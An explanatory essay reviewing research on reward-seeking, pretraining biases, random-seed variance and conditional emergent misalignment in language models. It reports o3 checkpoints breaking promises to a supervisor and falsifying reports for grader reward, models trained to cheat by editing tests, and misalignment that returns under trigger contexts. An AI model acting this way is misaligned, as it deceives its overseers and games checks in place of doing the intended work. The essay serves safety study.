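Moving the correct answer to another position shows whether a model learned to "choose A" or "solve the problem". No similar change is available to distinguish the goal of doing what the developers intend from the goal of doing whatever earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Both goals lead to the same actions as long as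 the model's grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards what the developers intend.

An experimenter can sometimes create a conflict just by stating in the prompt that the grader prefers something the user does not want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray text about a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

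But a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test. In another transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. An experimenter who saw only the answer would have concluded that the model was loyal to users. A reward-seeking model can choose whatever it thinks the real grader will reward, regardless of the conflict in the prompt, so changing the scenario may not reveal its motive.

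Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs, meaning the information in its weights that guides its behaviour. They fine-tune copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts about what graders reward. The documents don't describe how AI models respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then give every copy the same tasks, without stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

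A single new belief would leave the result ambiguous. Suppose that a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python programming language, and starts to write them. It may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users want list comprehensions too. To rule out the second explanation, the researchers give each copy a pair of opposed beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers a feature f and the developer prefers its opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's answers that contain f, the measure is

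gap = R(grader for f, developer against) − R(grader against f, developer for).

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the developer, and zero for one that follows neither. For most comparisons, the researchers compute it from log-odds instead of plain shares, so that changes still show up in features that start out very rare or very common.

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The documents concerned three harmless coding habits and described the preferences of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gaps in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was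 clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced the coding habits with a choice between honesty and completing a task. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise under opposite beliefs:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
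|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the model's belief from "graders reward honesty" to "graders reward completion" multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. With the completion belief, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. The completion belief therefore changed little, perhaps because the model already behaved that way, and nearly all of the difference came from the honesty belief. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave similar results.

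The researchers validated the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three, but on the other three tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also checked the method on models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

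### What the belief experiments leave open

The method can miss reward-seeking because copies that can recite the new facts when asked sometimes fail to use them in a task. The rise might also occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The gaps between the other authorities stayed flat, but this is only partial evidence against that explanation, because a model that is indifferent between users and leadership would show no gap however well it remembered their preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other alternatives and found that none adequately accounts for the rise.

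The coding experiments used one fine-tuned copy for each combination of beliefs, so the reported error ranges reflect variation among sampled answers, not among copies. All four checkpoints also come from a single reinforcement learning run, and a second run with a new seed might produce more or less reward-seeking.

It is also uncertain whether an inductive bias caused the rise. If some of o3's training tasks gave full marks to solutions that cheated, the reward itself favoured attention to the grader, rather than leaving a bias to decide between equally rewarded goals. The experiment measures the result of training but does not show that pursuing the intended goal would have earned as much reward.

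The method comes closer to testing a goal than the always-A experiment does, because it measures what a model's choices depend on. But it can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and chance

Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines which stage gives models their cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational choice. In a typical test, a model must decide how much of a budget to allocate. One version of the question first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%, and the bias score measures how far this irrelevant number shifts the answer.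 Such tests concern only behaviour, since they don't involve a goal.

The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds, then scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases. Models that shared instruction data should have similar scores if the biases came from those data, whereas models that shared a pretrained starting point should have similar scores if the biases came from pretraining.

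Pretraining mattered more than instruction data, although the differences were small. The scores of two models were about 11% closer on average if the models shared their pretraining than if they did not (a distance of 1.18 against 1.33). They were roughly 4% closer if the models shared their instruction data (1.24 against 1.28). Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

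The seed affected some biases more than others, and some were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averages over three seeds correlated only moderately with the scores of the original fine-tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5), though the original models were also trained slightly differently. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that chance affects how strongly a bias shows but not the underlying tendency. Their claim about the underlying tendency is partly an assumption, because their causal model allows the seed to affect only the observed bias.

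In this study, the effect of "pretraining" also includes the effects of differences in architecture, size and text between OLMo and T5. Each model was pretrained only once, so any effect of chance in those two runs is counted as an effect of pretraining. Only repeated pretraining can separate the two.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide such repeats, with 50 pretraining runs that cover ten seeds at each of five sizes. The models are small, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy whatever the seed. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and in both the training error had suddenly spiked.

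Agreement on individual answers was weaker. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which ended at about 0.5. If two models choose among four options equally often, they agree by chance on 25% of questions, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. The pattern resembles that of McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT. But models this small often guess, and two models that guess will disagree even if neither has a preference. Measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds too, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests.

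*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five seeds at each model size from the same collection and compared the probabilities the models assigned to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Agreement between seeds rose sharply until about step 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. It then fell until about step 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding text in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest did not and ended about as far apart as they had been before training.

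Models trained from different seeds agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they ended further apart than they started, even though all of them kept improving throughout. Rising accuracy therefore does not imply that models are converging on one solution. Chance seems to matter most where the data provide the least evidence, as underspecification would predict.

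Larger models agreed more in this range, but 410 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue. Both studies concern predictions and answers in ordinary tests, and neither put two cues in conflict or tested for a goal.

### Tendencies that return in familiar contexts

A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, sometimes starts to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, a tendency called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examine this tendency after later training appears to have removed it. The usual tests for emergent misalignment are based on a model's answers and don't establish that the model pursues a harmful goal.

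Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They tested it with eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. After the full 10,000 examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format resembling the insecure code data, the share of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41%.

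The tendency returned only slightly. The 0.41% rate is about ten answers out of 2,400 (three seeds, eight questions and 100 answers to each), and most of those ten came from two questions. The conversational training had removed nearly all of the misalignment, even under the coding instruction.

The effect was far larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding instruction. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. This shows that a model can learn to limit bad behaviour to certain contexts. It is weaker evidence of persistence, because the researchers did not later try to train the behaviour away.

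MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a stronger case of persistence in an experiment that Dubiński and colleagues discuss. After models had learned to cheat for reward, safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misaligned behaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents. Similarly, training the always-A models on shuffled mathematics questions sometimes restored their performance in mathematics without changing their answers on other subjects. In both cases, later training mainly affected the situations it covered.

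The contexts that bring a tendency back can also depend on the seed. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. They added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, which provided an innocent explanation for those answers. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to prevent the behaviour when the instruction is absent.

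It worked in nine of ten seeds, and those nine models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction. When the researchers instead told them to be funny in roleplay, some gave their name as Hitler in up to 90% of answers and others never did.

### Whether "inductive bias" is the right term

Researchers disagree about what to call such tendencies. Some object that "inductive bias" usually describes something much more basic, such as a convolutional network's reuse of the same filters, while a tendency to deceive, or to do what developers intend, is far more abstract. They prefer "generalisation propensity", meaning the kind of solution a model tends to learn by default when several would achieve a similar training error.

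That is almost the standard definition of an inductive bias, so the disagreement is mainly about how abstractly to describe the solutions. The newer term makes clear that nobody has yet derived these tendencies from the architecture or the training algorithm, while the older one connects them to a large body of work on simpler networks. Any account of language models will have to be consistent with that work.

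In practice, whether a preference counts as an inductive bias depends on where the learning procedure begins, which can be hard to decide. For a developer who fine-tunes an existing model, the pretrained weights are part of the procedure, so any preference they produce is an inductive bias. For someone who studies the whole training pipeline, the same preference may be something the model learned from its data, like the shape bias that Feinman and Lake produced with their labels. The cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues traced to pretraining are therefore inductive biases for the developer, but may not be for someone studying the whole pipeline.

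Some evidence links the abstract tendencies to what is already in the network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used models' internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule and found no strong case of a run that fitted the training data equally well but was better aligned overall. These results suggest that the pretrained network helps determine where misalignment will appear. To find out whether the pretraining text, the architecture or chance made the network that way, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining and change one of these at a time.
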